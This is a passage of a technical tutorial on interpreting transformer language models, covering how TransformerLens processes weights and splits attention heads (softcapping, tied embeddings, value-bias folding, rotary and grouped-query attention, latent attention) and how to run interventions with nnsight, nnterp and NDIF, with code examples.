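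Google has changed its use of capping more than once. The documentation for its Gemma library lists `final_logit_softcap=None` for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but Gemma 4's configuration file sets the cap to 30 again. The architecture section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention the cap, so a student should look for `final_logit_softcapping` in a model's configuration rather than rely on the report or the previous version's setting.

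A student can see the cap's effect in version 3 by comparing the model's returned logits with the cached tensor at `unembed.hook_out`, which holds the logits before the cap. Direct logit attributions add up to the differences between logits in that tensor, apart from any bias.

### One matrix used twice

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. This saves 38.6 million parameters, a large share of a small model. Folding already makes the two copies differ, and `center_unembed` then subtracts $\bar u$ from $W_U$ alone.

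TransformerLens 3 has to copy the matrix shared by the embedding and unembedding before it centers the unembedding. Subtracting $\bar u$ from the embedding as well would remove the same vector from the residual stream at every position. This would change GPT-2's predictions, because the LayerNorms subtract only the mean of a vector's coordinates and so wouldn't cancel the shift.

In the `raw` model from the previous section, loaded with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, the unembedding matrix still equals the transposed embedding matrix. `torch.equal(raw.W_U, raw.W_E.T)` should therefore return `True`, while the same check on the processed model should return `False`. But the older class stores the two matrices as separate parameters, so they will diverge if a student fine-tunes `raw`. HuggingFace's version keeps them identical throughout training.

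The tie also restricts what GPT-2 can learn. Recall that the direct path from embedding to unembedding can store which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $w$ is the final gain, this path adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_k\, e_{t,k}\, e_{v,k}$$

to the logit of $v$ after $t$. (The approximation leaves out the mean that LayerNorm subtracts from $e_t$.) Swapping $t$ and $v$ leaves the sum unchanged. Apart from differences in $\sigma$, the path must therefore favor "Barack" after "Obama" as strongly as "Obama" after "Barack". English isn't symmetric like this, so GPT-2 needs its attention and MLP layers to learn which word comes first. In fact, the direct path's top guess in GPT-2 is usually the token it started from, since a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself.

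A student who looks only at the processed weights is unlikely to notice that the embedding and unembedding matrices were tied. Even multiplying $W_E$ by $W_U$ doesn't reveal the symmetry that tying produces, because centering subtracts a different number from each row of the product. The `tie_word_embeddings` entry in a model's HuggingFace configuration shows whether they are tied.

### Which questions about logits are safe

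| Quantity at one position | Centering, no cap | Centering a capped model by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking of the tokens | same | same |
| Difference between two logits | same | changes |
| Probabilities and loss | same | change |
| Logit of a single token | changes | changes |

The middle column applies to the logit lens too. Its rankings and probabilities at each layer survive centering, but the individual logits don't.

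Comparing individual logits with HuggingFace's is therefore a poor test of whether TransformerLens loaded GPT-2 correctly. A better one looks at how the differences vary across the vocabulary:

```python
shift = (model(prompt) - raw(prompt))[0]

print(shift.mean(-1))   # one number per position
print(shift.std(-1))    # close to zero everywhere
```

`model` is the processed GPT-2 from the attribution example. If the standard deviation isn't close to zero, something other than centering has changed the output. To get the original logits back, a student has to reload the model, because TransformerLens's compatibility mode overwrites the weights and can't restore them.

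Single logits can also be misleading in experiments that never involve HuggingFace. Suppose a token's logit is 15 in the centered model and −35 in the original, and an intervention lowers the final $\sigma$ by 2% without changing anything else. Ignoring biases, the centered logit rises to 15.3 and the original one falls to −35.7, so students using different models would disagree about whether the intervention helped the token. They would agree if they used log probabilities, because the probabilities change in the same way in both models.

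Centering the unembedding matrix almost never affects text generation. TransformerLens's documentation describes generation as unaffected, which is correct for picking the top token and for sampling at any temperature. HuggingFace's repetition penalty is an exception, because it divides a repeated token's logit by a constant if the logit is positive and multiplies it if negative. A penalty of 1.2 lowers a repeated token's logit from 12 to 10, below a new token's logit of 11. If centering has first lowered both logits by 10, the penalty lowers the repeated token's logit only from 2 to 1.67, which is still above the new token's 1.

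## Attention heads as separate matrices

Folding and centering change the values in GPT-2's weights. TransformerLens also changes their shape, so that every attention head has matrices of its own.

### From one fused matrix to a head axis

HuggingFace's GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in a block with a single matrix, `c_attn`, which has 768 rows and 2,304 columns. The first 768 columns produce queries, the next 768 produce keys, and the rest produce values. Within each third, each head has 64 adjacent columns, so head 7's query matrix is columns 448 to 511. One large multiplication runs faster on a GPU than 36 small ones, but the code doesn't mark where head 7 begins.

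TransformerLens splits this matrix into `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V`, each with shape (12, 768, 64), where the first axis is the head. Slicing the matrix into thirds by hand works for GPT-2 but can fail for other models. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, CodeGen stores its fused matrix in four partitions, each holding queries, then values, then keys. A student who slices that matrix into thirds gets three matrices of the right shape, but each mixes query, key and value weights.

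The output matrix seems harder to split, because GPT-2 joins the 12 `z` vectors end to end and multiplies all 768 numbers by one 768 × 768 matrix. But the first 64 rows of that matrix only ever meet the first head's numbers, and so on:

$$[z^0, z^1, \dots, z^{11}]\,W_O = \sum_h z^h\, W_O^h$$

Splitting the attention weight matrices by head is exact. *Rethinking Value and Output Matrices in Multi-Head Attention* (McCormick, 2025) describes $W_O$ as a concatenation of independent per-head projections that the usual notation hides.

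### Where a head looks and what it copies

With separate matrices, a student can multiply out a head's attention score. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$,

$$\sqrt{64}\;s_{ij} = (u_i W_Q + b_Q)(u_j W_K + b_K)^{\top} = u_i W_{QK}\, u_j^{\top} + b_Q W_K^{\top} u_j^{\top} + \text{terms without } j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. The softmax compares the scores of different keys for the same query, so it cancels the terms without $j$, just as it cancels a shift in all the logits. Those are the only terms that contain $b_K$, so GPT-2's key biases have no effect on its predictions. The query bias does have an effect, because it gives some tokens a higher score whatever the query is.

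Leaving biases aside, the head then adds this to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, u_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

$W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. TransformerLens returns them as `QK` and `OV`. The name `OV` seems backwards because Elhage and colleagues, who introduced these products, put matrices to the left of vectors, while TransformerLens puts them to the right. The docstring in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) explains the difference, with an apology.

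The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are both sums of parts, $u_i W_{QK} u_j^{\top}$ is a sum with one term for each pairing of a part of $u_i$ with a part of $u_j$. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through such interactions between features.

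A student can also study a head without running the model. The matrix $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ has one row and one column per vocabulary token, and each entry estimates how much attending to the row's token raises the logit of the column's token. A head that copies tokens has large entries on the diagonal. For GPT-2 the full matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 10 GB, so TransformerLens stores the factors and computes only what the student requests. The estimate assumes that the head reads a bare embedding, which is less realistic in later blocks, where the residual stream also contains the output of earlier layers.

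The products also show how heads work together. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry" again. One head can write "the previous token was Harry" at the position of "Potter". A head in a later block can search for that note from the second "Harry", then copy "Potter". For this to work, the first head's $W_{OV}$ has to write in directions that the second head's $W_{QK}$ reads on the key side. `all_composition_scores("K")` measures this overlap for every pair of heads, using

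$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}})^{\top}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high score means that the second head could use the first one's output, and a student still needs an intervention to find out whether it does.

### Many factors, one product

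$W_V$ and $W_O$ mean little separately. For example, a toy head with one value dimension might have $W_V = (1, 2)^{\top}$ and $W_O = (3, 1)$. For the input $(1, 0)$, `z` is 1 and the output is $(3, 1)$. With $W_V = (10, 20)^{\top}$ and $W_O = (0.3, 0.1)$, the output is the same, but `z` is 10. A student who compares the sizes of `z` in different heads to see which one writes more could therefore rank them wrongly.

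GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, which gives much more freedom. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (M^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. A few lines confirm it, using the processed GPT-2 from the attribution example:

```python
import torch

attn = model.blocks[5].attn
W_QK = attn.W_Q[7] @ attn.W_K[7].T

M = torch.randn(64, 64, device=W_QK.device)
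new_Q = attn.W_Q[7] @ M
new_K = attn.W_K[7] @ torch.linalg.inv(M).T

print((new_Q @ new_K.T - W_QK).abs().max())   # zero up to rounding
```

So it makes no sense to ask what the 12th coordinate of a GPT-2 query represents. An MLP neuron is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

TransformerLens has an optional setting, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, that picks a particular pair of factors. It uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as $U S V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is diagonal. For the OV product it sets $W_V = US$ and $W_O = V^{\top}$. Multiplying by this $W_O$ preserves length, so `z` has the same length as the head's output. In the toy head, $W_O$ becomes roughly $(0.95, 0.32)$, and both `z` and the output have length 3.16.

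There is no reason to favor either side of $W_{QK}$, so the setting gives $\sqrt S$ to each. It treats the query and key biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. TransformerLens labels the method experimental and leaves it off by default. Turning it on changes `z`, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary `z` will no longer work.

### Folding the value biases

The value bias is why ablating a GPT-2 head can give different results with and without weight processing. Its contribution to `z` is easy to work out:

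$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_j W_V + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j W_V + b_V \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}}_{=\,1}$$

The attention weights sum to 1, so the head adds $b_V W_O$ to the stream at every position, whatever it attends to. `fold_value_biases`, which is on by default in compatibility mode, therefore sets every $b_V$ to zero and moves the total into the layer's output bias:

$$b_O \leftarrow b_O + \sum_h b_V^h\, W_O^h$$

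After this, a head's output at a position contains only what the head moved from that position or others. This helps with attribution, because a head with a large value bias would otherwise seem to matter on every prompt. `fold_ln` runs first and adds the LayerNorm bias to $b_V$, so this constant also ends up in $b_O$. The head outputs alone then no longer sum to the layer's output. A student who splits all 12 attention layers into heads has to add the 12 output biases back, which `accumulated_bias` does.

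Llama and many other recent models have neither value biases nor a bias in their norms, so there is nothing to fold.

### The prepended token

The softmax also means that a head must always attend to some token, so heads with no relevant token tend to attend to the first position. According to TransformerLens, these heads lose information from whichever token is there. The library prepends a start-of-text token, which takes that position so that the first real word can be processed like any other.

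The extra token changes the attention patterns that students see:

```python
_, with_start = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
_, without = model.run_with_cache(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
print(with_start[name][0, :, -1, 0])   # weight on the start token, per head
print(without[name][0, :, -1, 0])      # weight on " When" or "When", per head
```

Inactive heads tend to attend to the first token. The prompt begins with "When", so without a start token, a student could mistake these heads for ones that detect conjunctions. When the start token is included, the heads attend to it instead, producing a bright first column in a plot of the attention pattern. Beginners see such plots early because TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* has them display every head in GPT-2's first attention layer.

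In an attention heatmap, a bright first column makes the other columns look faint. If a head gives 0.6 to the start token and 0.3 and 0.1 to two words, the first word still gets three times the weight of the second, and dividing those two weights by their sum makes this easier to see. The weight on the start token also doesn't determine how much the head writes, because that depends on the length of $u_0 W_{OV}$ too.

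In version 3, a forward pass can include a start token that `generate` leaves out. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* states that `generate` accepts `prepend_bos` but ignores it, because changing the tokenizer's own format can make the generated text worse. A student who passes the " Mary" and " John" prompt as a string would therefore analyze 15 tokens but generate from 14. The student can avoid this by calling `to_tokens` once and using the result for both the forward pass and `generate`.

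### Models with a learned sink

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a built-in alternative to resting on the first token. Hugging Face's *GptOss* describes their attention sinks as "learnable auxiliary tokens", which suggests that each sink has a key and a value. In the model code on Hugging Face, a sink is a single learned number $r_h$ per head. The code adds it to the list of scores, takes the softmax, and throws away the sink's share:

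$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{r_h} + \sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, so the last step of the derivation for value biases fails. If the sink receives a share $p_i$ of the attention, the value bias contributes $(1-p_i)\,b_V W_O$, which varies by position.

Suppose $r_h = 1$ and a head attends to three tokens. If their scores are all 0, the weights sum to 0.52. If one score rises to 2, they sum to 0.78. Folding would add the whole bias in both cases. It would be exact only if the sink supplied the missing share through its own value vector equal to $b_V$, but the architecture doesn't give the sink a value vector.

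This matters for gpt-oss because, unlike Llama's, its queries, keys, values and outputs have biases. TransformerLens lists `fold_value_biases` as having the "same numerics", with no exception for models with sinks. Students who use compatibility mode on gpt-oss should pass `fold_value_biases=False`, or at least compare log probabilities with and without it. The size of the error depends on the trained biases. The key biases also matter in gpt-oss, because adding a constant to every real token's score takes weight away from the sink.

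### Rotary embeddings

GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream, so $W_{QK}$ reads it like any other information. Llama and most current models use rotary embeddings instead. They divide each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score becomes

$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\;s_{ij} = (q_i R^{\,i})(k_j R^{\,j})^{\top} = u_i\, W_Q R^{\,i-j} W_K^{\top}\, u_j^{\top}$$

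leaving out biases. There is now a different matrix for every distance $i-j$. With a single pair that turns 60° per token, and a query and key both equal to $(1, 0)$, the product is 1 at distance 0, then 0.5, −0.5 and −1 at distances 1, 2 and 3. A head that strongly matches a word nearby could avoid the same word three tokens back. Real heads combine dozens of pairs. In the original design the fastest turns by one radian per token and the slowest needs tens of thousands of tokens for a full turn.

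The library's `QK` property returns $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which is right only at distance 0, when a token attends to itself. According to its docstring, the product alone determines the result, and a student who learned this on GPT-2 gets no warning that it is false for Llama. To study a rotary head from its weights, the student has to choose a distance and insert the rotation. The correct rotation depends on the model, because GPT-J rotates neighboring coordinates together while GPT-NeoX pairs each coordinate in the first half with one in the second. A comment in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.abstract_attention* says the two should be equivalent and that the programmer has "absolutely no clue why" they differ.

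Rotation also removes most of the freedom to choose factors. $M$ has to commute with $R$, so it can rotate and rescale each pair but can't mix pairs that turn at different speeds. A pair of query coordinates in Llama therefore has some meaning, because its speed affects whether it can track short or long distances. Refactoring $W_{QK}$ by singular value decomposition mixes the pairs, which would change the model's predictions.

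BLOOM keeps position separate from $W_{QK}$ by subtracting a multiple of the distance between tokens from each attention score. One $W_{QK}$ therefore describes what a head looks for at any distance, and a single number per head describes how quickly its attention falls off.

### Normalized queries and keys

Qwen3, Apertus and OLMo 3 also apply RMSNorm to queries and keys before rotating them. With gains $g_q$ and $g_k$, and leaving out the rotation,

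$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\;s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i \odot g_q)\cdot(k_j \odot g_k)}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)\,\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)}$$

The numerator is still bilinear, but the whole score is not. Dividing by $\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)$ scales all of a query's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the tokens. Dividing by $\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)$ can change the order. For example, suppose the query is $(1, 1)$ and the keys are $(4, 0)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$. The plain dot products are 4 and 3, so the first key scores higher. After normalization with a gain of 1, they are 1.41 and 2, so the second key scores higher.

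A student can still split the score into pairs of parts if they hold both denominators fixed. This is the same approximation as holding $\sigma$ fixed in direct logit attribution, and it fails in the same way when an intervention removes one of the parts.

TransformerLens's source code shows that OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMoE normalize the queries of all heads together, as one long vector, so changing one head's query affects the others. If a student sets one head's query to zero before this step, the root mean square falls and every other head's query grows. With 32 heads that have queries of equal magnitude, the others grow by only 1.6%, but a student who measures the effect of one head's query would also be measuring slight changes in the other 31.

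These steps also break a useful beginner's exercise, recomputing an attention score from one cached query and one cached key. In the older loading class, `hook_q` and `hook_k` come before normalization and rotation, so on Qwen3 their dot product won't match the cached score. Students can get the right answer by using `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` instead.

### Query heads that share keys and values

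While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token. To save memory, many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key serves four query heads. (A docstring in TransformerLens's attention code gets this wrong, saying that such models have fewer query and key heads than value heads.)

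TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows how the older class fits this into its per-head format. For a Llama 3 8B prompt of six tokens:

| Name | Shape | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `_W_K` | (8, 4096, 128) | the stored key weights |
| `W_K` | (32, 4096, 128) | each stored matrix repeated four times |
| `hook_k` | (1, 6, 8, 128) | the keys as the model computes them |
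| `hook_k`, ungrouped | (1, 6, 32, 128) | a separate copy for each query head |

A student who looks only at `W_K` could conclude that heads 0 to 3 learned identical keys during training. Setting `W_K[5]` to zero in place works on GPT-2, but in a grouped model the library rebuilds `W_K` each time code reads it, so the edit changes only a temporary copy and leaves the model unchanged. Version 3 reshapes the weights using the real number of key-value heads, as TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* sets out.

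By default, editing a key at `hook_k` affects all four query heads that use it. The edit in the last row of the table requires `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, which lets a student change the key for head 2 without changing it for heads 0, 1 and 3. No change to Llama's own weights or keys could do this, so it would be a mistake to infer that Llama could learn to adjust head 2's key separately. The edit is still a reasonable way to find out which of the four heads relies on the key, much as editing the input of one LayerNorm shows what a single layer reads from the residual stream.

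$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are still correct for each query head, apart from the effects of rotation and normalization, but they are less independent than in GPT-2. All four heads in a group read values from the same 128-dimensional subspace and differ only in where they write them. Refactoring each head separately would give the four heads different value matrices, but the model stores only one for the whole group.

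Some newer models also share keys and values across layers. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that only the first 15 of Gemma 4 E2B's 35 layers compute keys and values. The other 20 reuse those of an earlier layer, so editing one key can affect attention in many layers. Laguna XS.2 has different numbers of query heads in different layers, so its query weights can't all be stacked into one tensor with a layer axis and a head axis. It also multiplies each head's output by a gate, so $W_{OV}$ alone doesn't determine how strongly the head writes to the residual stream.

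### Latent attention

DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models use multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token and rebuilds all the heads' keys and values from it. In simplified form, with $c_j$ for the stored vector and $e_i$ for a similar compressed version of the query's input,

$$k_j^h = c_j\, B_K^h \qquad v_j^h = c_j\, B_V^h \qquad q_i^h = e_i\, B_Q^h$$

The compression includes a normalization, so a student can't multiply the steps together into a single $W_Q$ or $W_K$ that reads the residual stream. Part of each key also bypasses the compression to carry the rotary position. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention` module therefore offers no `W_Q`, `W_K` or `W_V` for these models. It provides hook points for the compressed vectors, `hook_q_latent` and `hook_kv_latent`. Editing `hook_kv_latent` changes the keys and values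 of every head at once. `hook_q` comes after the rotation in this module but before it in the older class.

Leaving out the rotary part, the score is $e_i\, B_Q^h (B_K^h)^{\top} c_j^{\top}$, so each head still has one matrix that determines where it attends, as $W_{QK}$ does in standard attention, but this matrix compares compressed vectors. DeepSeek's design depends on this identity for its efficiency, because the model can apply $(B_K^h)^{\top}$ to the query and compare the result with $c_j$ directly, without rebuilding any keys. McCormick (2025), in *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, presents the method as a reworking of the standard attention algebra that reduces the number of memory reads.

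Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B departs further from the GPT-2 picture. According to Raschka, it compresses queries and keys, then mixes each with those of nearby tokens before computing the scores. A score therefore depends on more than the two tokens it connects, so no matrix between $u_i$ and $u_j$ can reproduce it.

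## Working on the original model with nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens 3

TransformerLens gives each of GPT-2's attention heads its own matrices, but HuggingFace's code has only fused matrices that cover all the heads. nnsight runs that code unchanged and lets a student read and change values during the run, so the student has to work with HuggingFace's names and layouts.

### One intervention, step by step

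This code repeats the earlier ablation of head 7 in block 5:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
prompt = "The cat sat on the"

with model.trace(prompt):
    clean = model.output.logits.save()

with model.trace(prompt):
    z = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input
    z[:, :, 448:512] = 0
    stream = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
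    ablated = model.output.logits.save()

change = ablated.log_softmax(-1)[0, -1] - clean.log_softmax(-1)[0, -1]
```

Each `with model.trace(prompt)` line opens a trace, and the indented code specifies what to read or change during that run. The first trace only keeps the logits. The second uses `transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj`, the path of a module in HuggingFace's GPT-2, and `print(model)` displays all such paths. `c_proj` multiplies by the output matrix $W_O$, so its input is the 12 `z` vectors joined end to end, and head 7 occupies entries 448 to 511. The next line sets those entries to zero. `stream` is the residual stream after the block, and `.save()` keeps it for use after the trace.

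`stream` has shape (1, 5, 768). TransformerLens would return six positions for this prompt because it adds a start-of-text token and HuggingFace's GPT-2 tokenizer doesn't. To compare the two ablations, the student has to pass `prepend_bos=False` to TransformerLens.

NNsight's guide for AI agents explains how a trace runs. When Python reaches the `with` line, nnsight reads the block's source code, compiles it into a function and skips the block itself. It then starts GPT-2's forward pass and runs the function in a second thread. Only one thread runs at a time. At `c_proj.input`, the function pauses until GPT-2 is about to call `c_proj`. A PyTorch hook then passes the tensor to the function, which edits it while GPT-2 is paused. When the function gets to `h[5].output`, GPT-2 continues with the edited tensor until block 5 has finished.

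The values inside the block are therefore real tensors. A student can print the length of `z`, or write an `if` statement that edits `z` only when its length exceeds a threshold.

### Recording a graph or running alongside the model

nnsight originally worked differently. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a design in which the code inside the block computed nothing. It recorded a graph of operations, which nnsight joined to the model's own graph and ran after the block closed. One kind of edge carried an activation from the model to the user's operations, and another carried the result back. In the ablation above, the first would bring `z` out, a recorded operation would set 64 entries to zero, and the second would send the edited tensor to `c_proj`.

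Inside the block, the student worked with placeholders. A forum post by the nnsight team, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, describes `.save()` as the boundary between fake tensors inside the block and concrete ones outside. A fake tensor has a shape and a data type but no numbers. nnsight could use it to catch an out-of-range index before running a large model, but an `if` statement could not test its value because it had none.

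The two designs therefore produce different errors:

| What the student writes | 2024 design | Current design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read block 9, then block 2 | works | `OutOfOrderError` |
| Print an activation | shows a placeholder | shows the numbers |
| `if` on an activation's value | needs a special function, `nnsight.cond()` | works |
| Edit block 2 using block 9's output | invalid | error |

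The last row fails in both designs because block 9's output depends on block 2's, so a student who sees the error learns about a real dependency in transformers. In the graph, the edit would create a loop, and in the current design, block 2 has already run by the time block 9's output exists. The student needs two traces, one to save block 9's output and another to use it.

`OutOfOrderError` is less reliable as a lesson because it follows the order in which the code runs, which can differ from the dependencies between the model's components. In Pythia, attention and the MLP both take the block's input, but HuggingFace's code runs attention first. A student who accesses the MLP's output before attention's output gets the error, and could wrongly conclude that the MLP uses attention's output.

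### Mistakes that raise no error

The most common mistake with nnsight is forgetting `.save()`, which is easy to notice because the value is missing afterwards. Saving the same tensor before and after an edit is harder to spot. If a student saves `z`, sets head 7 to zero in place, and saves `z` again, both names refer to one tensor, which now contains the zeros. The two saved values are identical, so the edit seems to have done nothing. Saving `z.clone()` before the edit keeps a separate copy of the original values.

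During text generation, the nnsight loop `for step in tracer.iter[:]` runs the student's code at every generated token but has no fixed end. When the model stops generating, the loop is still waiting for another token, so nnsight skips any code after the loop in the same block and gives only a warning. The current nnsight documentation recommends a bounded loop such as `tracer.iter[:5]`.

A trace can also run several prompts in one forward pass, each with its own code. Activation patching between two prompts then needs a barrier, a line in both pieces of code that makes the second wait for the first. Without it, the second prompt's code tries to use the activation before the first prompt's code has received it. NNsight's guide lists omitting the barrier as a mistake that raises a `NameError`, but its section on batching copies an embedding between prompts without one. Using two separate traces,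 as in the ablation code, is slower but avoids the problem.

### Values inside a module

Ordinary PyTorch hooks can't reach a local variable, such as the attention weights inside GPT-2's attention module. nnsight's `.source` can. It rewrites the module's code so that every function call gets its own access point, and `print(model.transformer.h[5].attn.source)` displays the code with the name of each call beside it. One line of GPT-2's attention code is

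```python
attn_output, attn_weights = attention_interface(...)
```

and nnsight names the call `attention_interface_0`. Its output is a pair, with the attention weights second. The guide's example for extracting attention patterns takes `.output[0]`, which is the first item, the weighted average of the value vectors. Shapes expose the mistake. For a five-token prompt, the pattern should have shape (1, 12, 5, 5), with two position axes.

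The student also has to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, because faster versions of attention never store the full pattern.

Editing the pattern takes more care than reading it. `attention_interface` has already used the weights to average the value vectors when it returns, so overwriting the second item it returns changes nothing in the model. The student has to apply `.source` again to the function itself and edit the weights after the softmax but before they are multiplied by the values. In TransformerLens, overwriting `attn.hook_pattern` does this in one step.

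These names come from HuggingFace's source code, so renaming a function there can break a student's experiment. Dumas lists this as a limitation of nnterp, which uses `.source` to provide attention patterns.

### Running large models remotely

Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 GB for its weights at 16-bit precision, and the 405-billion-parameter version needs about 810 GB. Few students have that much GPU memory, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey of 184 interpretability papers suggests that few researchers do either. Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

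NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs and runs nnsight code on them. The student's computer builds the model's module tree without any weights, which is enough to print the paths and write the experiment. Adding `remote=True` then sends the experiment to the server:

```python
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in", remote=True):
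    hidden = llama.model.layers[-1].output.save()
```

Only saved values come back, so doing calculations inside the block can reduce the amount of data returned. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the full logits for a 1,000-token prompt would take up about 256 MB at 16 bits, while the difference between two logits is a single number.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a computing node with four H100 GPUs. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, but NDIF avoided the time spent loading weights. In their setup, remote execution was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

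Sharing one copy of a model imposes some limits. NDIF, as the paper describes it, doesn't give users direct access to the parameters and permits only approved operations, so a student who wants to test a change to a weight matrix has to imitate it by editing activations. NDIF also can't provide access to closed models such as Claude, whose owners would have to run a similar service themselves.

Remote runs also break code that changes something outside the block. If a student creates an empty list before the trace and appends to it inside, the list stays empty because the server can't update it on the student's computer. The student has to create the list inside the block and call `.save()` on the list itself.

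### What the module tree shows and what it leaves out

Working with nnsight teaches students how real model code is organized. They learn that GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one matrix, that Llama uses three, and that "head 7" is only a range of columns. They also learn that some important quantities have no module of their own. For example, GPT-2's residual stream between attention and the MLP is available only as the input of the second LayerNorm, which in block 5 is `transformer.h[5].ln_2.input`.

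The module tree doesn't give them a common vocabulary, as these names for block 5 show:

| Quantity | TransformerLens 3 | nnsight, GPT-2 | nnsight, Llama | nnterp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream after the block | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `transformer.h[5].output` | `model.layers[5].output` | `layers_output[5]` |
| Attention layer's output | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` | `transformer.h[5].attn.output[0]` | `model.layers[5].self_attn.output[0]` | `attentions_output[5]` |
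| Queries | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` | first third of `attn.c_attn.output` | `self_attn.q_proj.output` | – |
| `z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` | `attn.c_proj.input` | `self_attn.o_proj.input` | – |
| MLP neurons | `blocks.5.mlp.out.hook_in` | `mlp.c_proj.input` | `mlp.down_proj.input` | – |

The second row needs `[0]` because HuggingFace's attention modules return a tuple, with the layer's output first and the attention weights second. Whether a module returns a tuple or a plain tensor doesn't affect the mathematics, but getting it wrong can ruin an experiment.

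### The release that changed what layers return

In version 4.54 of HuggingFace's Transformers library, the Llama and Qwen blocks began returning a tensor instead of a tuple containing it. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

It is easy to see how. Suppose a student wants to set the residual stream at the last position to zero:

```python
model.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -1] = 0
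```

If the output is a tuple, `output[0]` is a tensor of shape (prompts, positions, 4096) for Llama 3.1 8B, and `[:, -1]` selects the last position of every prompt. If it is not a tuple, `output[0]` selects the first prompt, which has shape (positions, 4096), so `[:, -1]` selects the last of the 4,096 coordinates at every position. Python raises no error, so a student who changes one number per position instead of the whole vector at the last position would probably conclude that the last position hardly matters.

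GPT-2 has changed in the same way. NNsight's guide, written for version 0.5 and later, gets the residual stream from a GPT-2 block with `.output[0]`, but in the documentation for version 0.8.4 the block's output is a plain tensor. Students following an older tutorial should print the shape before editing anything.

nnsight itself has also changed what an index means. In the forum post's example, `.input` is a nested tuple, and `.input[0][0]` gets the tensor out of it. Now `.input` is the tensor, so `.input[0][0]` returns the vector at the first position of the first prompt.

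### What nnterp adds

nnterp fixes both the names and the tuples. When it loads GPT-2, it renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`, and it does the equivalent for each other architecture it supports. `model.layers_output[5]` then returns a tensor on any of them, whether or not the underlying module returns a tuple. The original names still work, and so does everything else in nnsight.

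On loading a model, nnterp runs the model briefly and checks four things:

- module outputs have the expected shapes
- attention weights sum to 1, if the student has switched on access to them
- changing an activation changes the output
- skipping layers has only the effects it should

According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day of its release. They can't prove that every name points to the right tensor, since different tensors can have the same shape.

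nnterp standardizes few names, as the dashes in the table show. They cover the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention layers and MLPs, plus attention patterns on many models. Dumas lists queries, keys, values and MLP neurons as future work, so students need to use each architecture's own names for these.

nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* also notes that activations in nnsight's cache keep their original names, not the ones nnterp assigns. Its example looks up `model.layers.0`, which is correct for Llama, but the page uses GPT-2, for which the note implies the name should be `model.transformer.h.0`.

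### Why TransformerLens gave up its own implementation

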